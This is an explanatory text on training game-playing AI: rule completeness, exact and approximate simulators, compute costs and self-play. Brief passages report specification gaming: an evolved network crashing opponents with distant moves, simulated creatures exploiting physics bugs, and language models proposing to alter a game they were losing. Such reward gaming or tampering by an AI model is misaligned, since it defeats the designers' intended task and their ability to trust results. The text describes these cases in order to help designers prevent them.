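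In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor reduce the game to ten rules that a program can apply without judging which stones are dead. After two consecutive passes, each player scores one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point connected through empty points to their own stones but not to the opponent's. In this position, each side has seven stones. Black also scores the four empty points at the bottom left, and White the four on the right. The three empty points at the top left touch both colours, so nobody scores them. The game is a tie at 11 points each.

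To avoid the tie, Black has to capture the dead stone before the game ends, by playing at a4 and b5 while White passes.

| Scoring | Black | White | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Black by 5 |
| Tromp-Taylor, as the board stands | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 + 4 = 11 | Tie |
| Tromp-Taylor, after Black captures a5 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Black by 5 |

The Japanese rules could not simply require Black to do the same. Each of the two capturing moves would fill a point of Black's own territory, so Black would win by three instead of five. The players have to agree on which stones are dead because a player who proves it by capturing them loses points.

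Japanese rule-writers struggled for decades to write Go rules that left nothing out. According to *Efforts at Formulating the Japanese Rules*, they first concentrated on defining life and death, found it difficult, and gradually moved towards rules that didn't need a definition. The 1989 rules nevertheless kept a definition. Go programmers often use a version of Tromp and Taylor's rules that forbids suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones, as *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* notes.

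A program can also follow something close to the Japanese rules if ordinary moves replace the agreement. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* (2021) does this with two clean-up phases after the players pass. The first lets them adjust to a change in the rules on repetition. In the second, every move earns its player a point. In the example, Black would lose two points of territory by capturing the stone at a5 but gain two for the moves, so Black would win by five again. These rules are much longer than Tromp and Taylor's, and they still score a few rare positions differently from the Japanese rules.

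Either set of rules gives a program a definite result to learn from, but the designer has to choose the set that matches the game they want played. Under Tromp and Taylor's rules, a tie is the correct result for a program that passes too early in the example, and training should teach it to capture first. Someone who expected Japanese scoring would think the program had given up a game it had already won. Some attacks on KataGo have exploited this kind of mismatch.

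### Games that could go on for ever

Rules also have to make sure that play ends. In Go, the main obstacle is the ko, a shape in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone, each time restoring the position from two moves earlier. The Japanese rules forbid recapturing in a ko on the next move. That stops the shortest loop, but with three kos on the board the players can legally repeat a longer one.

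If a whole-board position repeats in Go, the Japanese rules let the players agree to end the game without a result. An annotator of the English edition of the Nihon Ki-in's rules points out that the rules do not cover what happens if the players disagree. If they do agree, players in Japan replay the game, while British tournaments have treated it as a draw.

The Japanese rules allow both players to lose, for example if they discover after stopping that a move could still change the result and cannot agree to end the game. A loss for both players would break AlphaZero's search, which relies on the game being zero-sum.

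Tromp and Taylor prevent endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones, a rule called superko. Each of the 361 points is black, white or empty, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Every stone played must create a new arrangement, and two passes in a row end the game, so a game can last at most about twice that many turns. This proves that every game ends, but it doesn't make games short enough to train on.

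Ko has caused trouble even when a game did end. In a 1948 match game between Go Seigen and Iwamoto Kaoru, it was unclear whether Black had to use a move to protect a stone in the last ko. *Connecting a Final Ko* reports that officials first ruled that White had won by "one or two points". They later settled on one, citing the provisional rules then in force, but the margin would have been two under the laws that the Nihon Ki-in adopted in 1949. A reward for winning would have been the same under every ruling, while a reward for the margin would have had no definite value until the officials decided.

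The rules of chess also had a gap until 2014. A player may claim a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, explains that the 50-move rule exists to stop someone playing on indefinitely in a position that cannot be won. But both rules depend on a player making a claim, so a game could in principle continue for ever if neither player made one. FIDE, the international chess federation, closed the gap by making the draw automatic when each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move, or when a position occurs for the fifth time.

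The 75-move rule is enough to guarantee that every game ends. Each of the 16 pawns can move at most six times, which gives 96 pawn moves, and there can be at most 30 captures because the kings are never captured. Only pawn moves and captures restart the count, so it can restart at most 126 times. A game therefore has at most 127 stretches of up to 75 moves each, or 127 × 75 = 9,525 moves in total.

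Silver and colleagues made the draw automatic at the third repetition, or after 50 moves without progress, instead of requiring a player to claim it. This changes little because chess is zero-sum under the usual scoring. If playing on is better than a draw for one player, it is worse for the other, who would want to claim the draw anyway.

FIDE's (2022) laws also end the game at once if neither player could give checkmate by any series of legal moves. A program may not recognise every such position, but missing one only prolongs the game, because play on the board can then end only in a draw.

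The list of legal moves may also have had a gap, although chess writers dispute this. When castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook jumps to its other side, provided neither has moved. Futility Closet's *Outside the Box* (2009) describes a 1972 chess problem by Tim Krabbé in which White promotes a pawn to a rook on e8, then castles up the board by moving the king from e1 to e3 and the new rook to e2. Julia's Fairies (2021) credits the Danish problem composer Conrad Staugaard with spotting the loophole in 1907. Winter's *Castling in Chess* quotes handbook wording that, by 1980, required the king and rook to be on the same rank. FIDE's current laws allow castling only along the player's first rank. A programmer has to settle the question sooner, because code for castling must specify which squares the pieces move to.

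### Rules about playing the game

FIDE admits in the preface to its laws of chess that they cannot cover every situation, and it relies on arbiters' judgement. This does not make the game itself incomplete. Much of the rulebook deals with clocks, scoresheets, misplaced pieces and players touching the wrong piece. Barry Phease, quoted on Tromp and Taylor's page, describes provisions of this kind as "not rules of the game, but rules about playing the game".

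The two can be hard to separate when people play. In 2002, O Rissei and Ryu Shikun were filling the last neutral points in the fifth game of the Kisei, a major Japanese Go title match. According to Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002), Ryu asked whether the game was finished. O did not answer, and later said that he had not heard. O then threatened six of Ryu's stones, and Ryu did not defend them because he believed the game was over.

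The referee reviewed the video and consulted the sponsor and the association for about an hour. He found no evidence that O had agreed to end the game, so O could capture the stones. Ryu would have won by 3.5 points but had to resign. Under the written rules, the game stops when both players pass, but players often agreed that it was over and filled the neutral points informally. This dispute cannot arise in a program because passing is a move like any other, and the game record shows whether a player made it.

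A rule about captured stones decided another title in January 2025. China's Ke Jie had won the first game of the best-of-three LG Cup final against South Korea's Byun Sang-il. In the second game, Ke failed to put a captured stone on the lid of his bowl and lost two points under a Korean rule revised two months earlier. He then committed a second violation, which meant forfeiting the game.

In the third game, the referee penalised Ke for the same offence, according to Xinhua's *South Korea's Go association apologizes over disputed rules* (2025). Ke asked for a rematch, but the organisers refused and he withdrew. Byun took the title without winning a game on the board. The Korean association apologised five days later and acknowledged that Chinese players might not have had enough time to adapt to the rule.

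Players in Korea and Japan use captured stones to calculate the score, according to Global Times' *‘Rule violation’ leads to loss for Chinese Go player Ke Jie*. Tromp and Taylor's scoring uses only the stones still on the board, so the abstract game doesn't need a lid for captured stones or a rule about it. How much the rules have to cover depends on what the agent can do, so a designer who built a robot to handle real stones in a Korean tournament would have to include the lid in the rules.

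### What the training code adds

A person can make an illegal move, so tournament rules need a penalty for it. In chess, the arbiter gives the opponent two extra minutes after the first illegal move and usually declares the game lost after the second. Training code can make illegal moves impossible instead.

AlphaZero's chess network gives a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves, although White has only 20 legal ones at the start of a game. Silver and colleagues masked the illegal moves, which means they set the probability of each to zero and scaled up the rest to add up to one. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is illegal. After masking, the first has a probability of 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 and the third 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29.

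Masking prevents the program from choosing illegal moves, so the reward does not have to rank policies that include them. If the designer instead let the program try illegal moves and penalised them, the designer would have to decide how an illegal move compared with a loss. The program would also spend part of its training learning rules that its designer already knew.

Masking can also use information that the network lacks. The superko rule depends on every earlier position in the game, but AlphaZero's Go network received only the eight most recent. The program that applies the rules can keep the whole record and mask the forbidden moves.

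Training code also has to deal with games that would end eventually but take too long. Silver and colleagues stopped games that passed a maximum length based on the length of a typical game. They counted unfinished chess and shogi games as draws and scored unfinished Go games by Tromp and Taylor's rules. Any arrangement of stones can be scored under those rules, whereas chess has no official score for a game in progress.

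A cut-off is a new rule, and it can change what the program learns. If unfinished games count as draws, a losing player can avoid a loss by prolonging the game until the limit. In Go, the cut-off may come before a player has removed the dead stones. If it stopped the 5×5 game before Black captured the stone at a5, the program would record a tie in a game that Black was about to win by five.

These errors matter little if few games reach the limit, so the designer should count how many do. It also helps to include the total number of moves played in the network's input, as AlphaZero did for chess and shogi. Without it, the same position can lead to different results depending on how close the game is to the limit, and the network can't learn to predict the difference.

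### Five in a row on an endless board

Rules can be complete on paper and still fail when a computer runs them. The designer has to close any gaps in the rules, the program that applies them and the machine that runs the program.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which the rules were sound but the other two layers were not. In 1997, students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most programs searched through possible moves. One was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which repeatedly keeps and varies the networks that do best.

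The designers used an exponential function to convert the network's outputs into the coordinates of its next move, so that the coordinates could cover a wide range. With a plain exponential, an output of 10 would mean a distance of about 22,000 squares, and an output of 20 about 485 million. Networks evolved that won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

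The distant move was legal because a player may use any empty square on the infinite board. The opponents' programs failed because of how they stored the board. If a program keeps one byte for every square in the rectangle containing all the moves, two moves a million squares apart both horizontally and vertically require a trillion bytes. A program that listed only the occupied squares would have needed a few bytes for each. But no computer can store arbitrarily large coordinates, so even that program could not have handled every legal move.

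If the aim was to evolve a good five-in-a-row player, this was a specification failure, because a move that did nothing to build a row earned the reward for winning. The organisers could have required every move to be within, say, ten squares of an earlier one. That would have changed ordinary play very little and limited the memory each move could require. Declaring crashed games void would have been a weaker fix, because a losing player could still crash the opponent to avoid defeat. Chess and Go do not have this problem because their boards have a fixed size.

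The program that applies the rules can also go wrong without crashing. The first version of KataGo's rules scored a fairly basic position involving two kos differently from the Japanese rules. The developers corrected this around the start of 2021, but according to KataGo's documentation, networks trained under the old rules may still misjudge such positions. Users needed a new network as well as a new program because the old network had learned the mistake.

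If an agent can edit files on the machine running the game, it may be able to change the program that decides which moves are legal, and masking illegal moves would then be no protection. Malmqvist (2025) found in *Winning at All Cost* that language models shown a tic-tac-toe game they had almost certainly lost sometimes proposed altering the game instead of playing on.

### A checklist for closure

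A designer can use these checks before training begins:

- **Positions.** Play many games with random legal moves. Make the program stop with an error if it finds an unfinished position without a legal move, or a final position without a result.
- **History.** List everything the rules depend on besides the visible board, such as earlier positions, castling rights and move counts. Make sure that the program keeps track of it all.
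- **Judgement.** Replace every agreement, claim or referee's decision with a condition that the program can compute.
- **Scoring.** Ask an expert to score a set of awkward final positions by hand, and compare the results with the program's.
- **Length.** Prove that every game ends. If the longest possible game is too long to play, set a cut-off, decide how to score unfinished games and count how many there are.
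- **Illegal moves.** Mask them, or decide what they cost.
- **Resources.** Find the legal move that needs the most memory or time, and check that every program in the game can handle it.
- **Crashes.** Decide what result a crash or a timeout produces, and check that no player can gain by causing one.
- **Access.** Keep the board, the score and the opponent's program where the agent can change them only by making a legal move.

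## Building an exact simulator and counting what each game costs

In a plastic Connect Four set, a disc falls to the lowest free slot in its column. *Ludax*, a system that turns written rules for board games into fast simulators, reproduces the same game without simulating the fall (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025). Players place a piece directly on an empty cell, and the program allows only cells that are on the bottom row or directly above another piece.

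The rules of Connect Four define what counts as a move and what counts as a win. Once the rules cover every case, a program that applies them correctly has no modelling error, so every policy has the same expected reward in the simulator as in a real game against the same opponent. A flight simulator can have modelling error because its equations have to match a real aircraft.

The program can still contain bugs, but designers can test for them directly. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator for Generals.io, an online war game on a grid. They replayed the moves of 10,000 recorded games in both their simulator and the official engine, and compared every cell after every turn. Over nearly 3.9 million turns, they found only one kind of difference. After the winning capture, the official engine still adds that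 turn's new troops to the winner's total, which cannot affect the result.

A simulator is exact only for a particular set of rules. Straka and colleagues excluded two weekends when the site had added optional map features. In *Mahjax* (2026), Nishimori, Okano and colleagues offer two versions of mahjong. They checked one against logs of real play. The other is faster but omits some complicated rules, so a program trained on it practises a slightly different game.

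Real play can also involve things outside the rules. In a 23-game series against one opponent, Straka and colleagues' program lost only once, when its internet connection failed. The rules also don't determine how an opponent will play, so the designer has to supply opponents separately.

### Looking ahead and starting again

AlphaZero's search relies on exact rules. For each imagined move, the program computes the next position, checks whether the game is over and, if so, scores the result. The real game doesn't change during the search.

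A correct chess simulator predicts the effect of every move correctly, however far ahead the program looks. A model that was right about each move 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a 20-move line entirely right 82% of the time and a 50-move line only about 60% of the time.

A simulator can also start a game from any position. Backgammon players use this for "rollouts", which Tesauro describes as a way to compare moves. The computer sets up the position after each candidate move and plays it to the end several thousand times with different dice rolls. The move with the best average result is probably the best.

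Rollouts changed how experts open a game of backgammon. For about 30 years, nearly all had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by advancing a checker to a point where the opponent could easily hit it. In 1992, Bill Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured moving one of the back checkers instead. By 1995, the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) needed to restart games of Stratego, in which players cannot see the identities of enemy pieces. Stratego limits how one piece may chase another, so their simulator has to restore the history of the chase as well as the board.

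The simulator also stores the identity of every hidden piece. Sokota and colleagues used these records to train a network to predict the identities of the opponent's pieces, which a player in a real match sees only when the pieces fight. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from this network and simulates play from each one. The program beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

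### AlphaZero's millions of games

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion position samples. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to generate the games, and 64 of a newer type to train the network. They repeated the process from scratch for each board game.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
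| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games finished per second | 1,360 | 560 | 170 |
| Position samples per game | 65 | 119 | 137 |

Each of the 5,000 processors finished a chess game about every 3.7 seconds. A single processor would have needed just over five years to play the same games. Most of the work went into considering moves that were never played. At 800 imagined lines per move, a game with 90 moves in total requires 72,000 lines.

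Simulators have become much faster since then, largely because they can run thousands of games at once on GPUs, the chips most researchers use to train neural networks. *Pgx* (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023) introduced GPU simulators for about 20 games, including chess, Go, shogi and backgammon. Even the slowest managed about 100,000 moves a second on one GPU. Nishimori and colleagues report simulating mahjong under its standard rules at up to 1 million steps a second on eight GPUs. Straka and colleagues reached 42.8 million turns a second on a single newer GPU, about 4,900 times the peak speed of an earlier simulator on a 64-thread processor.

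These speeds are for random moves, which take almost no time to choose. In training, running the networks takes much longer than applying the rules. Sokota and colleagues designed their Stratego simulator for roughly 10 million updates a second, but their training run averaged about 340,000 a second on 16 GPUs. The run completed 163 million games in one week. Training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. If it cost $5,000, that is more than 30,000 games per dollar.

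### The price of one percentage point

Learning from results takes many games because a single result is weak evidence. A player can make an excellent move and still lose because of a mistake 20 moves later.

Measuring a player's win rate gives an idea of the numbers involved. If the true rate is p, the rate measured over n independent games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To get within a margin E, the designer therefore needs

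n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

For a win rate near 50% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 9,604 games.

| Margin at 95% confidence | Games | One a second | One a day | One a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 97 seconds | 14 weeks | 1.9 years |
| 5 points | 385 | 6 minutes | 1.1 years | 7.4 years |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 26 years | 185 years |

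Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. Comparing two players takes more games than measuring one to the same margin. A designer who measures each player separately needs 19,208 games for each to find the difference between their win rates to within one percentage point.

Running trials in parallel shortens the wait, but a laboratory would need 1,000 robots to finish 9,604 week-long trials in ten weeks. AlphaZero's designers also ran games in parallel, but each extra game took only a few more seconds of processor time.

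A learner can make many small adjustments, each based on weak evidence, and rely on the errors partly cancelling out, so it doesn't have to measure each version of itself this precisely. But it needs evidence for each adjustment, and the total can be far more than 9,604 games. At one game a week, AlphaZero's chess training would have taken about 850,000 years.

### What a learner loses outside games

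Tesauro warned in 1995 that tasks such as trading and robot control might lack three advantages of games. In a game, a program can simulate all of play without a real board or pieces. It can generate as much experience as it needs, and it acts by choosing among the positions that legal moves lead to.

TD-Gammon got the positions it had to score from the rules, but a robot's controller has to predict where each motor command will leave the arm before it can score the result. Tesauro called this prediction a "forward model" and noted that it could be complex to learn. He suggested starting with problems such as robot path planning, where choosing the path is harder than predicting how the motors will respond.

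DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned its own forward model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it a network with three parts:

- h turns the recent board positions into a list of numbers, the hidden state s₀.
- g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
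- f takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.

To look two moves ahead, MuZero computes s₁ = g(s₀, a₁) and s₂ = g(s₁, a₂), then applies f to s₂. The hidden states do not have to describe a board. In training, the program starts from a position in a finished game and applies g to the next five moves. It then adjusts all three parts to better predict the rewards, the result and the moves the search recommended.

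MuZero searched without the rules that AlphaZero used to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Its search could continue past checkmate, because it was trained to keep predicting the same result after the game ended. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this as success without any knowledge of the rules. MuZero did learn to plan without a simulator, but it still depended on a program that applied the rules. That program masked illegal moves at the start of each search, carried out the chosen move, ended the game and awarded −1, 0 or +1. MuZero trained on about 2 billion position samples, all from games played under the exact rules.

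Learned models also work better in some settings than in others. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to 100 times as long as it had in training. In Atari games, more searching stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because its learned model was less accurate there.

MuZero also used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames a second. A version that reused old games by searching them again with the latest network used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%, compared with 2,041% for the full version. Even 39 days of continuous practice for each task would be a lot for a physical robot.

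### Simulators that only approximate

The designer of a physical simulator has to decide how much error to accept. Take a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, in units that make its acceleration equal to −x, where x is its distance from rest and v is its speed. The simplest way to simulate it, Euler integration, moves time forward in steps of length h:

new x = x + hv and new v = v − hx.

The energy of a real spring of this kind is proportional to x² + v² and never changes. In the simulator, each step multiplies it by 1 + h². With a time step of h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% a step and reaches 2.7 times its correct value after 100 steps, which is less than two full bounces. With h = 0.01, simulating the same length of time takes 1,000 steps, and the energy still ends up about 10% too large. Better methods exist, but they also trade accuracy against speed. Chess simulators don't have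 this tradeoff, because a fast one and a slow one compute the same next position.

Training can find and exploit these errors. In the 1990s, Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures that could swim or jump. According to Lehman and colleagues, some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that Euler integration errors built up and drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked parts of their own bodies together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. Both were specification failures because, although rewarding speed or height was reasonable, the faulty physics let the creatures achieve them in ways no real animal could.

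Smaller errors can also put policies in the wrong order. Suppose every policy's expected reward in the simulator is within 0.05 of its real value. If policy A scores 0.70 and policy B scores 0.62, A might really be worth 0.65 and B 0.67. Only a gap of more than 0.10 between simulated scores guarantees the right order. The highest score is also likely to be too high, since errors in a policy's favour help it reach the top.

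Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the "reality gap". *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, explains that engineers can often correct a mismatch in a robot's shape or joint limits by modelling the robot more carefully. Friction, contact, motor delays and soft materials are harder to get right, and many simulators simplify contact or take coarse time steps to save computation.

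*Physical AI* (2026) recommends finding errors in a simulator's physics by sending the same commands to the simulator and the robot and comparing their responses. Straka and colleagues' replay test works the same way, but a robot's response will never match the simulator's perfectly.

*Physical AI* also describes an "objective gap", in which success in the simulator does not guarantee success in reality. A simulator might reward a robot for pushing a part in to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Modeling friction more accurately would not fix that reward, so the designer has to change the test for success.

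A game with clear results can still be hard to simulate exactly because of its physics. In the tabletop game Klask, players use magnets under the board to knock a ball into a goal. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a training platform that gives +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. The score is as clear as in chess, but the rules don't specify exactly where the ball will roll.

### Robot soccer and the "big world"

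Despite these problems, robots have learned soccer in simulation. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a program that trained against recent versions of itself with scoring as its only objective. It learned to stand up after a fall, dribble past a defender and shield the ball, without separate rewards for these skills. The program played for 140 simulated years, equivalent to more than 7 million ten-minute matches, before the company transferred it to a humanoid robot.

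Skild AI started its program from a model it had already trained on human data, including videos of people, whereas AlphaZero started from nothing. The company published a video of the real robot playing but no figures for how often it scored or fell.

*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) reports measurements from a different humanoid. When the robot was moving, its speed error was 19.14% in simulation and 21.53% in reality, the closest match among the skills tested. The ball was harder to simulate accurately. During training, the researchers randomly varied how quickly it slowed down, and the real ball fell within their range. But the simulated ball was rigid, whereas the real one squashed when kicked and left the foot faster. Training over a range of values prepares a robot for uncertainty about those values, but it does not add effects that the simulator leaves out.

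Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that simulators will always leave something out. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they present the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. They want agents to learn continually from their own experience, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

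This hypothesis makes one claim about agents and another about simulators. When Javed presented it at a seminar described by Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, he emphasised that for many problems the agent is too small to represent the best policy. Backgammon is also such a problem. It has more than 10²⁰ positions, far too many for TD-Gammon's network to evaluate perfectly, yet a short program can simulate the game exactly. An agent's limited size is therefore no reason to distrust simulators. The case against them depends on the world's workings being too complex to write down, as in the small example of the squashed ball.

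Skild AI's result suggests that a simulator can be good enough without being exact, at least for one robot playing a match. It doesn't refute Sutton and Javed, who are concerned with conditions that differ from those the agent learned. A harder test would leave the program unchanged for months while the robot's joints wear and the playing surface varies.

Skild AI is now extending the method to everyday tasks and suggests much longer training in simulated factories, construction sites and homes. That training would need simulators that cover far more objects and materials than a soccer simulator does. It would also need a definition of success, which soccer gets from its rules.

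## Using self-play to supply opponents of the right strength

A simulator can replace the board, but a two-player game also needs an opponent, and the opponent's strength affects how much information each result gives the learner. A beginner who plays a chess master loses every game whatever they try, so the results never show which of their moves were better. Winning every game against a much weaker player is just as uninformative.

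### How much one result can teach

If a player wins with probability p and there are no draws, the result of a game carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. At p = 0.5, a result carries exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a win would carry 6.64 bits because it is so surprising, but it happens only once in 100 games. A loss carries 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

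This is an upper limit, since some of the information in a result reflects luck, not skill. The opponent's strength also affects how many games it takes to notice an improvement. If a change in a player's style multiplies their odds of winning by 1.1, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4% against an equal opponent, but only from 1% to 1.1% against someone who beats them 99 times in 100. The last column of the table gives the number of games needed to measure the original win rate to within the size of the improvement, with 95% confidence.

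| Chance of winning | Bits per result | Chance after the improvement | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 52.4% | 1,700 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10.9% | 4,400 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.10% | 39,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.110% | 385,000 |

The simplest way to find an equal opponent is to copy the learner. If the two sides take turns moving first, a player and its copy each win half of their decisive games, whether they move at random or play at world-class level. Self-play therefore provides a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that get harder as the learner improves, without the designer having to write one. Tasks without an opponent need another source of rising difficulty, such as problems that a language model sets for itself.

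Draws make self-play less informative. If two strong chess programs draw 90% of their games and split the rest evenly, each result carries only 0.57 bits of information on average.

### Backgammon by trial and error

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) asked how much of TD-Gammon's success came from its learning formula and how much from backgammon and self-play. They replaced the formula with hill-climbing, which makes a random change and keeps it if it seems to help.

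Pollack and Blair's network had 3,980 weights, all of which started at zero. In each generation, the program made a challenger by adding small random numbers to the champion's weights, and the two networks played each other. At first, a challenger that won more than half the games became the champion. The networks improved quickly but then declined to mediocre play, because a lucky challenger could displace a better player. They named this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months.

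They made two changes to reduce the effect of luck. The networks played games in pairs, with the same dice rolls but the sides swapped, so two identical networks would always win one game each. A successful challenger also no longer replaced the champion, but only pulled its weights 5% of the way:

new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger.

A challenger initially had to win three games out of four. Pollack and Blair raised this to five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000.

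After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The best network that Pollack and Blair evolved won about 45%.

Even with self-play, the test a learner has to pass can be too hard for it. When Pollack and Blair repeated their run ten times with the same schedule for raising the standard for challengers, only one of the ten networks was competitive. In the other nine runs, the standard had risen too early, and hardly any challengers could meet it. Pollack and Blair then raised the standard only when more than 15% of recent challengers had succeeded, and all ten networks became competitive.

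They also compared opponents. They used the champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the original run, each as a fixed opponent for new learners. The new champion and its challenger both played this opponent with the same dice, and the weights changed only if the challenger won all its games and the champion lost all of its games. In a fourth version, the current champion was the opponent.

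Learners with the weak opponent improved quickly, then slowed as they began to win most games. Those with the strong opponent improved very slowly at first and sped up as their chance of winning approached 50%. Over four runs of each version, self-play did better on average than all three versions with fixed opponents.

The update rule helps explain this pattern. Suppose the champion and the challenger each play one game against the opponent, both have about the same chance p of winning, and their results are independent. The probability that the challenger wins and the champion loses is then p(1 − p), which is 25% at p = 0.5 but only about 1% at p = 0.01. The strong opponent in this experiment was not at master level, since it won only about 40% of its games against Pubeval. A world-class opponent would presumably have slowed learning much more.

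### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair believed their networks roughly matched Tesauro's first self-taught networks of 1992. They concluded that his learning formula had helped but was not essential. They could not compare the networks directly because Tesauro had tested his against Gammontool, which they did not have.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested his old networks against Pubeval. A network with almost the same design as Pollack and Blair's won 55.7% of 10,000 games, and a larger one won 60.2%. He estimated that the difference between winning 56% and 40–45% of games was 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

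Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear evaluation, which gives each feature of a position a fixed value and adds the values up. Such an evaluation might give a block at a certain point the same value whatever the rest of the board looks like. Pubeval uses one linear evaluation for races and another for everything else. A network that had learned to use context should have been able to beat Pubeval.

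When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best network won 41% of its games against Pubeval. The network stopped improving while its weights were still so small that it behaved almost exactly like a linear function.

Tesauro was still surprised that hill-climbing worked at all, and thought it worth studying. His reply shows that the learning formula strongly affected how well the networks played. But it does not undermine the comparison between opponents, because Pollack and Blair used the same network and update rule with all four opponents.

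### What backgammon does for a learner

Before TD-Gammon, self-play had a poor reputation because programs that taught themselves tended to develop eccentric strategies that failed against experts. Tesauro gave several reasons why backgammon was different.

Random games of backgammon are very long, but they always end. Checkers move backward only when an opponent hits them, and the dice keep the players from repeating the same moves forever, so even an untrained network gets a result to learn from.

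The dice also make the games vary. A chess program that always chose its highest-rated move would repeat the same game against its copy until its weights changed. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls, so four successive turns can produce 21⁴, or about 194,000, sequences of rolls. Tesauro warned that without this variety, a program might develop "some horrible strategy" that worked only in the narrow range of positions it reached against itself. Researchers had found such problems in checkers and Go.

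Backgammon positions are also easier to evaluate approximately. A small change in the position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning, whereas in chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw. Tesauro found that his networks first learned linear rules, such as the rule that lone checkers are bad, and that these were enough to play better than a typical human beginner. This may also explain why Pollack and Blair's networks played as well as they did.

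Pollack and Blair added another reason, which they called reversibility. They collected 100 self-play games for each move number and played out every position with 200 different dice sequences. As long as the two sides could still hit each other's checkers, each player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. Even at 15%, the result carries 0.61 bits of information, so a program can still learn from the rest of the game after a bad opening.

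Dice alone do not make a game reversible. Monopoly has dice, but a player who buys the best properties early collects more and more rent, and the others rarely recover.

In games without dice, designers have to add the randomness themselves. They can start training games from random positions, force the opening moves, or have the program choose its moves partly at random. Nicol Schraudolph and his colleagues used the last method for Go in 1994. They gave each move i a probability proportional to

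exp(vᵢ / T),

where vᵢ is the program's estimate of the move's value and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. If two moves have values of 0.6 and 0.5 and T is 0.1, the program chooses the better one 73% of the time. At T = 1, it does so only 52% of the time.

AlphaZero picked its training moves partly at random. It also added noise to the network's move probabilities before each search, so that the search still considered moves the network had rated as unlikely. Because of this randomness, a player can lose a training game through a move it would never choose in a serious one. AlphaZero also cut off long games, so even aimless play produced a result.

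### What theory promises in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game where the players take turns going first, every policy averages zero reward against a copy of itself, whether it plays like a beginner or a world champion. A learner's score against its copy therefore cannot be used to tell whether it has improved.

To rank policies in a two-player game, the designer must therefore say which opponents matter. One cautious choice is to judge each policy by its average reward against whichever opponent does best against it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game,

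max_A min_B J(A, B) = min_B max_A J(A, B),

provided that the players may choose their moves at random. The left side is the best average that one player can guarantee against every opponent, and the right side is the lowest average to which the other can hold them. If the game favours neither side, both are zero, so there is a policy that no opponent can beat on average.

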